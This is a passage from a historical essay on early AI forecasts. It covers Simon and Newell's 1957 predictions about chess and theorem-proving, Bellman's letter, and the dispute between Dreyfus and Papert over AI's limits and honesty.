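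When the program did play, its goals did not make it stronger. Newell, Shaw and Simon later compared all three chess programs and concluded, in a passage Dreyfus quotes, that they played "roughly the same quality of chess (mediocre)" in about the same computing time. The new program examined far fewer positions but spent far longer on each. This was a respectable result for a theory of human thinking, since people play in a somewhat similar way, but it gave no particular reason to think the method would produce a champion sooner than plain search. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces the other approach, which combines search with a formula for rating positions, from the earliest chess programs to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997.

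### Newell's caution in 1955

Newell had presented his first ideas for a chess machine at the same conference as Selfridge and Dinneen. He chose chess because a player can never examine all the relevant information and must still move in a limited time. He proposed a machine that would work with goals and rules and improve them through experience. But he had no program yet, and warned that his mechanisms were "so complicated that it is impossible to predict whether they will work".

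Two years later, Newell and Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967. Dreyfus emphasized the contrast, treating the 1955 paper as the sober beginning of a story that went wrong. But Newell's warning concerned one design, while the forecast covered any design produced in the next ten years, so he could doubt his own plan and still expect the field to succeed.

Even so, little had happened in between to settle the doubt. The Logic Theorist had shown that a complicated heuristic program could run and do something interesting. The Los Alamos and Bernstein programs had shown that a computer could beat a beginner at chess by other means. Nobody had yet tested a chess program built on goals, and the 1958 paper reported no such test.

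### From the programs to the ten years

Simon gave his grounds for the predictions in half a sentence. He based them on "these developments" and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". With the rest of the talk filled in, the reasoning seems to go like this:

1. People solve ill-structured problems with heuristics, and a computer can use heuristics too.
2. After about three years of work, computers can already prove theorems, play games, recognise letters and compose music.
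3. Research will continue at this speed.
4. So ten years will be enough for a chess champion, an important theorem, admired music and a psychology written in programs.

Simon stated the first two steps and more or less implied the third. The fourth follows only if we add two assumptions he did not state. One is that difficulty rises evenly with skill, so that taking a program from good amateur to champion requires no more work than taking it from nothing to beginner. The other is that computers would be fast enough.

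The four predictions also required very different amounts of further progress. A judge whom Simon considered competent had already told him that the Illinois computer's music was "aesthetically interesting", which is not so far from "considerable aesthetic value". Researchers were already using the Logic Theorist to predict how people solve problems. But mathematics programs had to advance from textbook exercises to an important discovery, and chess programs from beating beginners to beating everybody. Simon gave all four predictions ten years, which suggests that he was choosing a round number more than calculating one.

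The programs used several different methods. The Los Alamos group examined every move, Samuel tuned the weights of a formula, and Selfridge and Dinneen filtered images and counted blobs. Only the Logic Theorist and the unfinished chess program applied the theory of heuristic problem solving. Together the programs were evidence that clever people could get computers to do many things, one at a time, with a new idea for each. Minsky, who was no pessimist about AI, wrote in 1960 that a heuristic program must work well on a variety of problems to count as successful, and he doubted that any one simple mechanism would make an efficient general problem solver. Newell and Simon had also seen the need for generality and were starting on the General Problem Solver in 1957, but it had no results at the time of the talk.

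In 1957 Simon could see computers quickly taking up new tasks, but his chess and theorem predictions required them to get much better at tasks they had already taken up. He had almost no evidence for estimating how fast that would happen. The two working chess programs were about a year apart, and both played at beginner level, one of them on a smaller board. Samuel's program had improved with practice, but it played checkers. Bernstein, who knew as much as anyone about programming chess, was more careful about dates. In *Scientific American* in June 1958, he and his colleague Michael Roberts wrote that machines might learn from their games against people "some day – not overnight".

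Simon said that any large, fast computer could be programmed to show intuition and insight, which suggests that he thought the machines of 1957 were already nearly adequate. His reason was that speed matters much less if good heuristics keep the search small. He also knew that speed alone would not be enough. Minsky remarked that even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy could not search chess to the end. His remark rests on an estimate of 10^120 possible chess games, which was available to Simon because the mathematician Claude Shannon had published it in 1950.

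But if the heuristics were not good enough, the forecast would have to depend on faster machines, and even a much faster machine could search only slightly deeper. In 1956 IBM had agreed to build Los Alamos a computer that it hoped would be about a hundred times as fast as the 704. With 30 moves in each position, every extra ply multiplies the work by 30, so a hundredfold gain in speed adds log 100 / log 30, or about 1.4 plies. With Bernstein's seven moves, it adds about 2.4. Both gains are small compared with the ten plies a program must search to see a sacrifice succeed five moves later.

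Once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can greatly reduce its search by skipping the other replies to that move. This method, now called alpha-beta pruning, can at best double the depth a program reaches in a given time. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* lists Newell and Simon among the method's several independent inventors. It also quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who said that the early chess programmers, Bernstein included, had not noticed the method. Even with pruning, the work still multiplies with every ply.

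The assumption about how difficulty grows with skill was probably the weakest, and the evidence against it came from chess players. A talented player can learn to beat beginners in weeks but takes years to become a master, and most people who try never do. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found one reason in the 1940s. Masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for a few seconds, while weaker players could not, yet the masters did not search much further ahead. Their advantage seemed to come from what they recognised. A program with a handful of goals had no such knowledge and no way to acquire it.

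Simon was not a strong chess player. George Baylor, a student who played him in about 1960, recalls in the Chessprogramming wiki that he won and that Simon told him he had the better "program". Hans Berliner, an American master who later won the world correspondence championship and wrote chess programs at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that he laughed at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess" and saw nothing in the RAND program that resembled even master play.

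Berliner wrote his recollection after Simon's death in 2001, when the outcome of the forecast was known, and he got some details wrong. He dated the talk to 1956 and remembered it as Simon's inaugural address as the society's president, but Simon and Newell gave it as a banquet address in November 1957. He also said he had read the articles on the RAND program, but the main one appeared almost a year after the talk, so he may well have laughed in 1958 or later.

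Even without hindsight, he had a sound reason to laugh. The programs of November 1957 played like beginners, as any master could have seen from their games. Nobody knew how much stronger each extra ply or goal would make a program, so even a master could not have said how long the remaining improvement would take. That uncertainty was a good reason to doubt the ten-year forecast, but it was no basis for a different date.

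## First responses and further forecasts, 1958 to 1965

Soon after the talk appeared in print, the mathematician Richard Bellman objected to it in a letter to *Operations Research*. Bellman worked at RAND, as did Newell, and in 1953 had introduced dynamic programming, a family of algorithms for planning a series of decisions. According to Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism*, the journal received his letter on 20 March 1958 and printed it with a reply from Simon and Newell.

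### Bellman's letter and the reply

Bellman (1958), in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, offered a Principle of Optimism to anyone who wanted to be a prophet "with honor in their own time": "Never make negative predictions." The phrase about honor is a joke on the Gospel saying that a prophet has no honor in his own country, and it matches a biblical joke in Simon and Newell's note.

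The joke means, roughly, that people benefit from making hopeful forecasts. Someone who promises a chess champion in ten years gets attention at once and any embarrassment much later, while someone who says it can't be done gets little attention and can be proved wrong by a single good program. This is a reason to discount hopeful forecasts in general, because people have a motive to make them whatever they know. But it is not evidence that this particular forecast was wrong. Showing that would take an argument about chess or mathematics.

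Bellman also summarised the four predictions rather loosely. He described the one about psychology as the "dependence of the major part of the field" on computers, but psychologists could depend on computers for all their statistics without writing any theories as programs. He wrote that a computer would dethrone the current chess champion, although Simon had only said that a computer would be champion within ten years.

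His other complaint was about the sentence on machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that he thought it "irresponsible" to use such terms of machines without carefully stating what they meant, and that he saw mysticism in it. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them one by one. They wrote that they had not explained the terms because the terms meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

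This has some merit. People say that a child has learned checkers when the child plays better than before, without first defining "learn". Samuel's program also came to play better. If that is enough to say the child has learned, Bellman should have explained why it was not enough for the program.

But a reader who heard that the Logic Theorist "thinks", in exactly the human sense, would expect much more than it could do. A student who has proved 38 theorems of *Principia* can usually explain one of them, find a mistake in a friend's proof and take up another subject next term. The Logic Theorist could do none of this. The reply made clear what Simon and Newell meant, but left open whether the words fit the programs of 1957. The dispute didn't affect the four predictions, since none of them contains the words "think", "learn" or "create".

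Bellman's speciality, dynamic programming, bears on another claim in the talk, that most practical problems had no feasible algorithm. The workshop with 20 jobs would need about 77,000 years to check every order for the one with the lowest cost of resetting its machine. Dynamic programming avoids most of that work. Once the workshop has finished a given set of jobs, later costs depend only on which job came last. The computer can therefore build up from small sets to large ones, keeping just the cheapest order for each combination of set and last job.

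For n jobs this takes about n(n − 1) × 2^(n − 2) steps. For 20 jobs that is about 100 million steps, which the same computer would finish in under two minutes. Bellman published the method in 1962 for the closely related problem of planning a travelling salesman's route.

The method would not have helped a foreman in 1958, because it requires storing more than a million intermediate results, far more than an IBM 704 could hold in memory. With 40 jobs, even the faster machine would need over 13 years. Simon's general point therefore still holds, but "no feasible algorithm" often meant only that nobody had found one yet.

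### Managers, psychologists and a librarian

Simon and Newell also told managers in the talk that researchers were "poised for a great advance" that would apply computers to judgement, intuition and complex decisions. About eight years later, Klahr and Leavitt quoted this promise in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs* and remarked on how similar their own predictions still were.

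By then computers had taken over much routine clerical work and some scheduling and stock control. Heuristic programs were "not yet much apparent in industry", and top managers' jobs had hardly changed. Klahr and Leavitt thought that business computing had been on a plateau for several years. They were sympathetic witnesses, since a Ford Foundation grant to Simon's institution paid for part of their research. They still expected a "heuristic spurt" within a few years, later than originally forecast.

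One early response in psychology was *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by George Miller and two colleagues. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, it came so close to Newell and Simon's ideas that Newell and Simon accused Miller and his colleagues of stealing them and getting them wrong. The published book cited Newell and Simon's work heavily. Most psychologists were much slower to take up computer models.

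The librarian Mortimer Taube attacked the whole field in a 1961 book. His first main argument relied on Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Taube concluded that a machine could not be intelligent. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replies that if the human brain is intelligent despite Gödel's theorem, a machine might be too. In any case, Simon's theorem prediction required a machine to prove only one important theorem, not every truth of arithmetic.

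Taube's next argument was better. He wrote that translation needs intuition because the words of two languages don't match one to one. But he gave little reason to think that computers could not have intuition, a claim Simon had denied. Muehlhauser stopped reading after four chapters. In the fourth, Taube seemed to argue that machines cannot learn while admitting that some programs had learned to play checkers.

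### The forecast for 1980

In 1960, Simon made a much broader forecast, writing that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", or by 1980. Muehlhauser traces the sentence to *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960), a fifty-page book in a series of published lectures. Simon returned to the subject in *The Shape of Automation* (1965), and later writers often date the forecast from that book.

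The four predictions named feats that a computer either would or would not have performed by November 1967. The 1960 sentence is harder to test because it names no specific feat, and "capable" allows for machines too expensive for anyone to have built. It also covers manual work, whereas the 1957 talk was about problems for the mind. In effect, it set a date for the talk's "visible future", in which machines would handle every kind of problem that people do.

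Simon based his forecast of the jobs people would have in 1980 on comparative advantage, the economic principle that work should go to whoever is relatively best at it, even if someone else is better at everything. If a machine keeps accounts a hundred times as fast as a person but digs only twice as fast, and machines are scarce, it is better to use the machines for the accounts and let people dig. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs done in rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of nonroutine problem solving, and in some face-to-face services.

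He took the same position in "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", a 1960 essay with predictions for 1985. He wrote that people were still at their best as flexible, general-purpose problem solvers with useful hands and legs that could cross rough ground. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that the essay's predictions had held up remarkably well, perhaps unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI.

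Because of this context, Muehlhauser doubts that the twenty-year forecast was about human-level AI. That seems only half right. Comparative advantage affects who does a job, and it can leave people with work even when machines are better at everything. But the forecast was about what machines could do, without exception. It failed, because in 1980 no machine could drive through city traffic, nurse a patient or hold an ordinary conversation.

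The context does show that Simon expected no great upheaval. The economist Robert Heilbroner reviewed *The Shape of Automation* and worried about unemployment or a glut of goods. Simon replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, using his own projections of average income: $14,000 in 1986, $28,000 in 2006 and $112,000 in 2046. These figures double every twenty years, growing about 3.5 per cent a year, with no acceleration once machines can do any work. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that cheap machines would soon replace everybody.

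Simon's book also argued that automation should raise wages on average, provided capital becomes cheaper relative to consumer goods, as Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) explains. In a made-up example, a coat sells for $10 and takes six hours of labour at $1 an hour, plus $4 of machine hire. Cheaper machines allow a new method that takes three hours and $5 of hire. At the old wage, a coat now costs $8 to make, so firms compete for workers until the wage reaches about $1.67 and the extra profit is gone. If the price of coats falls instead, the old wage buys more of them. Some workers may still lose, because the result applies only to the average.

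### Who knew of the forecasts, and who believed them

Other researchers made equally bold forecasts. Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved theorems in geometry, said in 1960 that "hardly an expert" would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years. Dreyfus called this the first prediction with a short enough deadline to have already proved completely wrong. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between about 1972 and 1989. Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed.

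Some academics overestimated what chess machines could already do. In 1959 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, told a philosophy meeting in New York that the machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game. At the same meeting the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines were "already capable of a good game". Newell, Shaw and Simon called the chess programs mediocre.

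The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised Gelernter's program for a proof that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years have failed to notice". The proof showed that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. Dreyfus found that Pappus had given the same proof in about AD 300.

The chess forecast had also reached the Soviet Union, where a cyberneticist called the ten-year estimate "conservative". Dreyfus took the remark from an essay by Paul Armer of RAND, which surveyed attitudes to intelligent machines and the arguments for and against them. A secondhand comment from one unnamed man is little evidence of what Soviet scientists thought. Another RAND researcher, Fred Gruenberger, wanted to aim higher than a world champion, at a program that "plays better than any man could".

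Dreyfus partly blamed the press for the impression that machines had performed such feats or were about to. He cited no newspaper or magazine that had printed the predictions, and the believers he quoted were academics and researchers. People often claim that journalists spread the forecasts between 1957 and 1960, which may be true, but they usually give no example.

Magazines covered the subject later. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in *Fortune*, began with the ancient fear that man-made devices might destroy their makers. A piece reposted in Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A* did discuss the predictions, but only with "Mr. Simon's decade almost up", and it largely repeated Dreyfus's criticisms.

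Specialists disagreed openly. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, described the limits of existing programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it assumed computers would stay as they were. Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied that these were "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

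Shannon sided more with Pierce. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer. In 1963 he expected "remarkable advances" in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but he thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". One could therefore think well of Simon's methods without accepting the dates he predicted.

Berliner recalled in the Chessprogramming wiki that many people had looked at the chess prediction "in wonder" and many "with disdain". Muehlhauser's impression is that Simon, Minsky and their most optimistic colleagues did not persuade most people. The surviving remarks are broadly consistent with this, but they come from a few prominent men who chose to comment. The earliest survey Muehlhauser found that asked computer scientists when machines would reach human-level intelligence dates from 1972.

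## Dreyfus's 1965 attack and Papert's reply

Hubert Dreyfus became interested in AI because of his students at MIT, where he taught theories of knowledge and perception in the early 1960s. According to Brey (2001), they told him that the computer had made those theories obsolete. They were referring to the work of Minsky's AI laboratory, also at MIT.

Dreyfus was mostly interested in European philosophers such as Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, as the University of California Academic Senate's *Hubert Dreyfus* notes. Both belonged to phenomenology, a school that studies experience as people live it. In a later article, Dreyfus admitted that intelligent machines would be "acutely embarrassing" to this school, and Papert (1968) quoted the remark against him in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Seymour Papert was a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, so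 he had a stake in the question too.

Dreyfus gave an informal talk at RAND in August 1964. RAND issued the written version, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, in December 1965, with a notice that the views were the author's own. The title compares AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

Dreyfus thought other philosophers were asking whether we should call a perfect robot conscious, or insisting that no machine could love or make moral choices, without checking whether a computer could play a decent game or read a simple sentence. The paper therefore opens with the four predictions, which were specific claims with a deadline, made by a founder of the field. Dreyfus hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare them with the results. Dreyfus (1972) wrote in *What Computers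 Can't Do*, the book that grew out of the paper, that no such meeting took place.

### Success and stagnation in four fields

Dreyfus thought AI kept repeating a pattern of early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulties. He looked for it in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition.

Samuel's checkers program was the success in game playing, while chess programs had made little progress. Dreyfus wrote that nine years after the Los Alamos program beat a beginner on a smaller board, the only improvement seemed to be that a machine now played poorly on a full-sized one.

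The Logic Theorist's 38 proofs led to the General Problem Solver, which could work out how to get three missionaries and three cannibals across a river without the cannibals eating anyone. But in a December 1962 paper on how to organise such programs, Newell admitted that most of the problems were "unsolved to some extent".

Translation researchers had a mechanical dictionary by 1954. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million, but still no program could reliably choose the right meaning of a word from its context.

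Pattern recognition had started more slowly. Programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to read hand-printed letters, but people usually had to tell them which features to look for. Dreyfus also found a failed forecast in this field to add to Simon's. In August 1957 Edwin Reifler had expected a device that could read a whole page at a glance "in about two years". Six years later, the translation researcher Anthony Oettinger did not foresee a versatile print reader.

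Papert replied that the pattern came from Dreyfus's choice of reading. Most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology that reprinted the earliest papers in each field, and anyone who read only those would find early successes and nothing later. Papert also thought that Dreyfus had mistaken a question of money for one of principle. A print reader had to cost less per word than a typist, and the moon project had about 10,000 times the research budget. He added that several dozen kinds of print reader were on sale by 1968.

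Papert's reply is a good answer about print readers and a fair complaint about the evidence, but it works less well for the other fields. A 1966 government report that Dreyfus quoted in his book found "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". In 1967 Newell and his colleague G. W. Ernst wrote that the code of the General Problem Solver should be "laid to rest", though they denied that they were giving up on general problem solvers.

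Papert also compared AI to aviation, in which the pioneers built whole aeroplanes and their successors worked on narrow problems of metal or mathematics. He argued that an outsider could mistake this narrowing for stagnation when it was a sign of maturity. He may have been right, but in 1968 an outsider could tell a maturing field from a stuck one only by waiting for results.

### Three things people do and programs did not

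Dreyfus then asked why the difficulties had appeared. He thought people handle information in three ways that no program of the time could copy.

Dreyfus illustrated what he called fringe consciousness with a chess player whom Newell and Simon had recorded thinking aloud. The player says he notices that an enemy rook is undefended, and then works through the moves that might exploit it. Simon's theory covered the working through, which Dreyfus called "counting out", but not how the player noticed the rook. Dreyfus thought the player could not have found it by checking every piece and its possible defenders in turn. He argued that cues from all over the board, at the edge of the player's attention, must have made that area look promising. He also asked why an unconscious search, if it had found the rook, did not go on to find the best move.

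Dreyfus's argument is clever but rules out little. Checking which of 16 pieces lack a defender is a small job, and a brain might do it quickly and unconsciously even if it could not search thousands of positions that way. Papert pointed out that a chess program has to look at every piece anyway, if only to list the legal moves.

Dreyfus had better evidence on the next ability, telling the essential from the accidental. Newell and Simon had compared the General Problem Solver, step by step, with a person solving the same logic problem. At one point the person saw that he should have applied a rule to only one side of a formula, and went back to correct the step. Nothing in the program corresponded to this. In another program, which made plans, the designers had sorted twelve logical operations into eight "essential" and four "inessential" ones before it ran. Dreyfus concluded that the insight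 had come from the programmers. He was right about that program, and the same was true of most pattern recognisers.

The last ability was ambiguity tolerance, which people use to understand language. The example came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a researcher who had lost faith in machine translation. In a story about a child who looks for his toy box and finds it, one sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel believed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out, and that giving a computer all the general knowledge it would need was a fantasy.

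Dreyfus added his own argument that the meaning of each word depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings are also unsettled. A person can leave all these meanings a little vague and still understand. A digital computer needs exact data, so it would have to determine what the other words mean before it could determine what any one of them means, which is circular.

Papert answered with two equations:

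x + y = 101
x − y = 99

Neither equation alone gives x or y, and each unknown depends on the other. But adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. A program can likewise handle several interdependent things by working on them together. Papert agreed that ambiguity was a serious practical problem in programming computers to understand speech and text, but objected that Dreyfus had not shown it to be insoluble.

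Papert thought Dreyfus repeatedly made two mistakes. The first was concluding that no procedure existed because he could not think of one himself. Dreyfus had written that a machine scanning the Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, would see them as equal. Papert said that some real programs were subject to an illusion in the same direction. The second mistake was comparing computers with people who never fail. Dreyfus had argued that a machine betting on horses must leave out some facts that might matter, such as an allergy to goldenrod, and so would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that this is also true of any person.

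### Four areas of activity

Dreyfus used the three abilities to predict where computers would succeed. He divided intelligent activity into four areas:

| Area | Examples | Prospects for digital computers in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context don't matter | memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | good |
| Simple formal: exact rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | noughts and crosses, checkers, elementary logic | good |
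| Complex formal: exact rules, but too many possibilities | chess, go, harder mathematics | "only a small extent" |
| Non-formal: meaning and context matter and nobody can state them fully | everyday language, riddles, distorted patterns | none |

Dreyfus's summary was blunter than his table, treating both the complex formal and the non-formal areas as impossible to program. He argued that significant progress in these areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the human brain was the only example.

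Dreyfus's classification was in some ways better than Simon's because it separated chess from drafting a sick-leave policy, both of which Simon had counted as ill-structured. The chess and theorem predictions belonged to Dreyfus's complex formal area, and the music prediction presumably belonged to the non-formal one.

But Dreyfus's explanation of why checkers was easy and chess was hard depended on a mistake in arithmetic. He wrote that in checkers a program could explore "all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert put the average number of legal moves at about seven in checkers and 30 in chess. A program looking 20 plies ahead in checkers would then have to examine 7^20, or about 8 × 10^16, lines of play. At a million lines a second, choosing one move would take about 2,500 years, so Samuel's program obviously did not search this way.

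Checkers and chess differ only in degree. With the effort needed to search 20 plies deep in checkers, a program could search between 11 and 12 plies deep in chess, since 30^11.4 is about equal to 7^20. A faster machine or a better way of skipping bad moves helps in both games. If checkers was within reach of digital computers, this comparison gave no reason to think chess was out of reach. The 1972 version of the table no longer lists checkers among the simple formal games.

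### The charges against Simon and Newell

Dreyfus also accused Simon and Newell of misleading people. He wrote that their chess program had lost its few recorded games, that a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in October 1960, and that they "kept silent" about this. When Simon next wrote about chess, in an October 1962 *Behavioral Science* article with Peter Simon, he announced a program that would play "highly creative" endgames. According to Dreyfus, the article gave the impression that the chess prediction was almost fulfilled.

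The quarrel was bitter on both sides. Dreyfus recalled in his book that speakers at a RAND meeting of computer scientists in November 1966 called his report "sinister", "dishonest" and "hilariously funny". When one of them defended Dreyfus's suggestion that people and computers should work together, Papert said, "I protest vehemently against crediting Dreyfus with any good." Papert titled a chapter of his own memo "Liars?".

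In that chapter Papert discussed the 1962 article in detail. He said that it reported experiments in which human subjects followed rules to find winning combinations. It did not announce a computer program, and Simon called the rules a "program" only by analogy. The positions came from the middle of the game, not the end. Dreyfus had complained that Simon mentioned, but didn't emphasise, that the rules covered only attacks in which the player keeps giving check. Papert found this restriction stated plainly in four places.

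Dreyfus repeated the charge in 1972 and slightly strengthened it, changing a program that "will play" these endgames to one that "played" them. In a note he added that the article's abstract omits the restriction, and he quoted its conclusion that experts find combinations because "their programs incorporate powerful selective heuristics". Here "programs" must mean something in the players' heads, which supports Papert's reading. Dreyfus had a fair point about the conclusion, which generalizes from one special kind of attack to expert chess players. But an overconfident theory of human chess is not evidence that Simon had exaggerated what computers could do.

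The charge of silence is harder to settle. Papert's main evidence against it was the report that called all three early chess programs "mediocre", which appeared in February 1963, four months after the article. Dreyfus quoted the report elsewhere in his paper. Both men attributed this verdict to Newell, Shaw and Simon, but Dreyfus's bibliography lists the report under Newell's name alone, so it is better evidence of Newell's candour than of Simon's. It also came more than two years after the ten-year-old's victory. Dreyfus was probably right that the designers were in no hurry to publicise their program's defeats, but he was wrong to suggest that they hid how weak it was.

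Papert did not defend the ten-year date when he wrote in January 1968, two months after the deadline. He described the chess forecast as well known, remarked that Dreyfus had not directly criticised Simon for his optimism, and went on to the question of honesty. According to Dreyfus, Papert had been a little bolder at the RAND meeting in 1966, where he called the prediction "a reasonable statement" of what researchers considered a possible goal for the near future, though this is a much weaker claim than a forecast with a date.

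### The proof about the isosceles triangle

The two men also fought over a very small piece of geometry, which Dreyfus offered as an example of how people exaggerated progress towards the theorem prediction. The theorem is that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. It comes early in Euclid, and its traditional name is the *pons asinorum*, or bridge of asses. The usual school proof draws an extra line from the top of the triangle to the base. A shorter proof needs no extra line. Let the triangle be ABC, with AB equal to AC:

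1. AB equals AC, angle A equals itself, and AC equals AB.
2. So triangles ABC and ACB have two sides and the angle between them in common, and are congruent.
3. So angle B equals angle C.

The trick is to treat one triangle as two, by reading its corners in a different order.

Ashby had praised Gelernter's geometry program for this proof, which Dreyfus traced back to Pappus. Dreyfus presented the praise as a sign of how little it took to make people think Simon's theorem prediction was coming true.

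Papert gave a different history. At a summer meeting on AI at Dartmouth College in 1956, Minsky proposed some simple rules for finding proofs in geometry. Before anyone had written a program, people tried the rules by hand on the triangle theorem, and to everyone's surprise the short proof came out. As the story spread, "Minsky's rules suggested" the proof became "a program generated" it, and later versions said a computer had invented it. The result encouraged Gelernter, who built Minsky's rules into a real program. By 1958 it was proving harder theorems, such as one about the line through the midpoints of a trapezoid's diagonals, for which it had to draw an extra line. Papert said that Gelernter's own papers did not mention the triangle theorem.

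If Papert's history is right, Ashby praised a computer for a proof that people had found with pencil and paper, and Dreyfus didn't notice the mistake, although his bibliography included Gelernter's paper. Dreyfus listed the triangle theorem among the program's early successes.

Dreyfus also quoted Ashby unfairly. He suggested that a naive reader would think the theorem important, but he left out a sentence in which Ashby said the proof was simple enough to write "in about three lines". Ashby admired the proof because it was short. Dreyfus called the theorem the first in Euclidean geometry, though it is the fifth proposition in Euclid's first book and the short proof depends on the fourth. He dropped the word "first" in 1972.

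Papert was too kind to Ashby, however. He called Ashby's remark "a very mild claim", but he had also quoted Ashby's conclusion that the proof settled forever "whether a machine can really produce something new". That is a large claim, and it rested on a proof that was neither new nor, by Papert's own account, produced by a machine. Dreyfus got much of the story wrong, but he was right that a leading scientist had greatly overstated what computers had done in mathematics. On either man's account, the episode did nothing to fulfil Simon's prediction, which required an important new theorem.

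Gelernter's failed forecast about number theory gave Dreyfus a stronger example. In 1960 Gelernter argued that three years earlier most people had thought his geometry program would not exist by 1960. Like Simon, he was extrapolating from the speed of recent work, and he inferred from one surprising success that a much harder one would follow. Papert, who praised Gelernter's program warmly, left this forecast out.

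### Dreyfus loses a game of chess

*The New Yorker* and other magazines used the story of the ten-year-old to make fun of AI. Papert then had what he called the pleasure of arranging a game between Dreyfus and a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. The program beat Dreyfus easily while another of his articles, which repeated the story, was in press.

A newsletter for AI researchers printed the moves, and its only comment was a phrase from Dreyfus's 1965 paper: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that this was a misquotation. He said he had been reporting the facts in 1965, not predicting that computers would never play well. In his book, he complained that Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* had repeated the mistake, and described himself as "a rank amateur".

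He was right that the sentence describes the situation at the time. In full, it says that "still" no program can play amateur chess, and that the world championship is only two years away. As far as anyone has shown, this was true.

But the rest of Dreyfus's paper did make predictions. He wrote that digital computers could handle games like chess only to a small extent, that the boundary was probably near, and that it "borders on self-delusion" to think otherwise. He also wrote that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot", though he softened this last remark by calling it only a practical objection for chess.

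Papert used the result to press Dreyfus on what the boundary was. If Dreyfus said that Greenblatt's program was not a significant advance because it was not world champion, then his limit excluded only superhuman play and didn't count against researchers who were aiming at ordinary human ability. If he said that it was significant, then his way of finding the boundary had failed its first test, and nobody had reason to trust it for language or vision. Dreyfus's reply about the misquotation doesn't address this argument.

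### The date and the limit

Dreyfus was right about only one of his two claims, that the chess and theorem predictions would not come true by the deadline. In 1972 he wrote that the ten years were "well up" and that the best chess program played at the level of a class C amateur.

Dreyfus deserves some credit for doubting the chess prediction, since Papert was still calling it reasonable a year before the deadline. But doubting it was not especially hard by December 1965, when eight of the ten years had passed and the programs were still mediocre. Dreyfus also didn't offer a better date. He distrusted short forecasts in AI generally, because researchers solve the easy problems first and then expect to solve the rest as quickly, and this was a real weakness in Simon's reasoning.

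Dreyfus's claim about the limits of digital computers was wrong. A digital computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, mainly by counting out moves, a method he thought could not go far enough. Digital computers now also translate, hold conversations and recognise faces, which he had considered entirely beyond them.

Dreyfus observed in a footnote that wherever anyone had compared programs with and without heuristics, in chess, checkers and logic, those without had done as well or better. He used this against Simon's theory of thinking, but he could equally have concluded that a computer might become very good at chess without playing as people do.

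Dreyfus's criticism of the programs of his own time has lasted better. The systems that now handle language are neural networks, which adjust millions or billions of numerical weights as they train on examples, instead of working from rules and facts that programmers wrote by hand. They are closer to the computer Shannon had hoped for in a passage Dreyfus quoted with approval, one that would work with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Both men suspected that this would take a new kind of machine, but neural networks are a new kind of program running on faster digital computers.

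Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the brain by solving the equations for its physical processes, but he dismissed the idea because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. He left a gap in his argument by not considering that something much cruder than a simulated brain might be enough.

In his 1972 book, Dreyfus withdrew some of these claims. He called it "an empirical question" how far heuristic programs could go in games like chess, though he thought Greenblatt's program had already reached "a point of saturation". He now emphasized the body more, arguing that people know what matters in a situation because they have bodies and needs. He still held that computers could not reproduce everyday human intelligence, but he limited the claim to "presently conceivable techniques". He also left open whether a computer might start like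 a child and learn.

By 1988 Dreyfus had some sympathy for neural networks, which were then returning to fashion. In a paper with his brother Stuart, he defended the idea behind them against researchers who preferred explicit symbols and rules, according to Chauvet (2018) in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*. The brothers mainly complained that rule-based programs could not cope with everyday knowledge, much as Dreyfus had argued in 1965.

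## Computer chess from the 1967 deadline to Deep Blue

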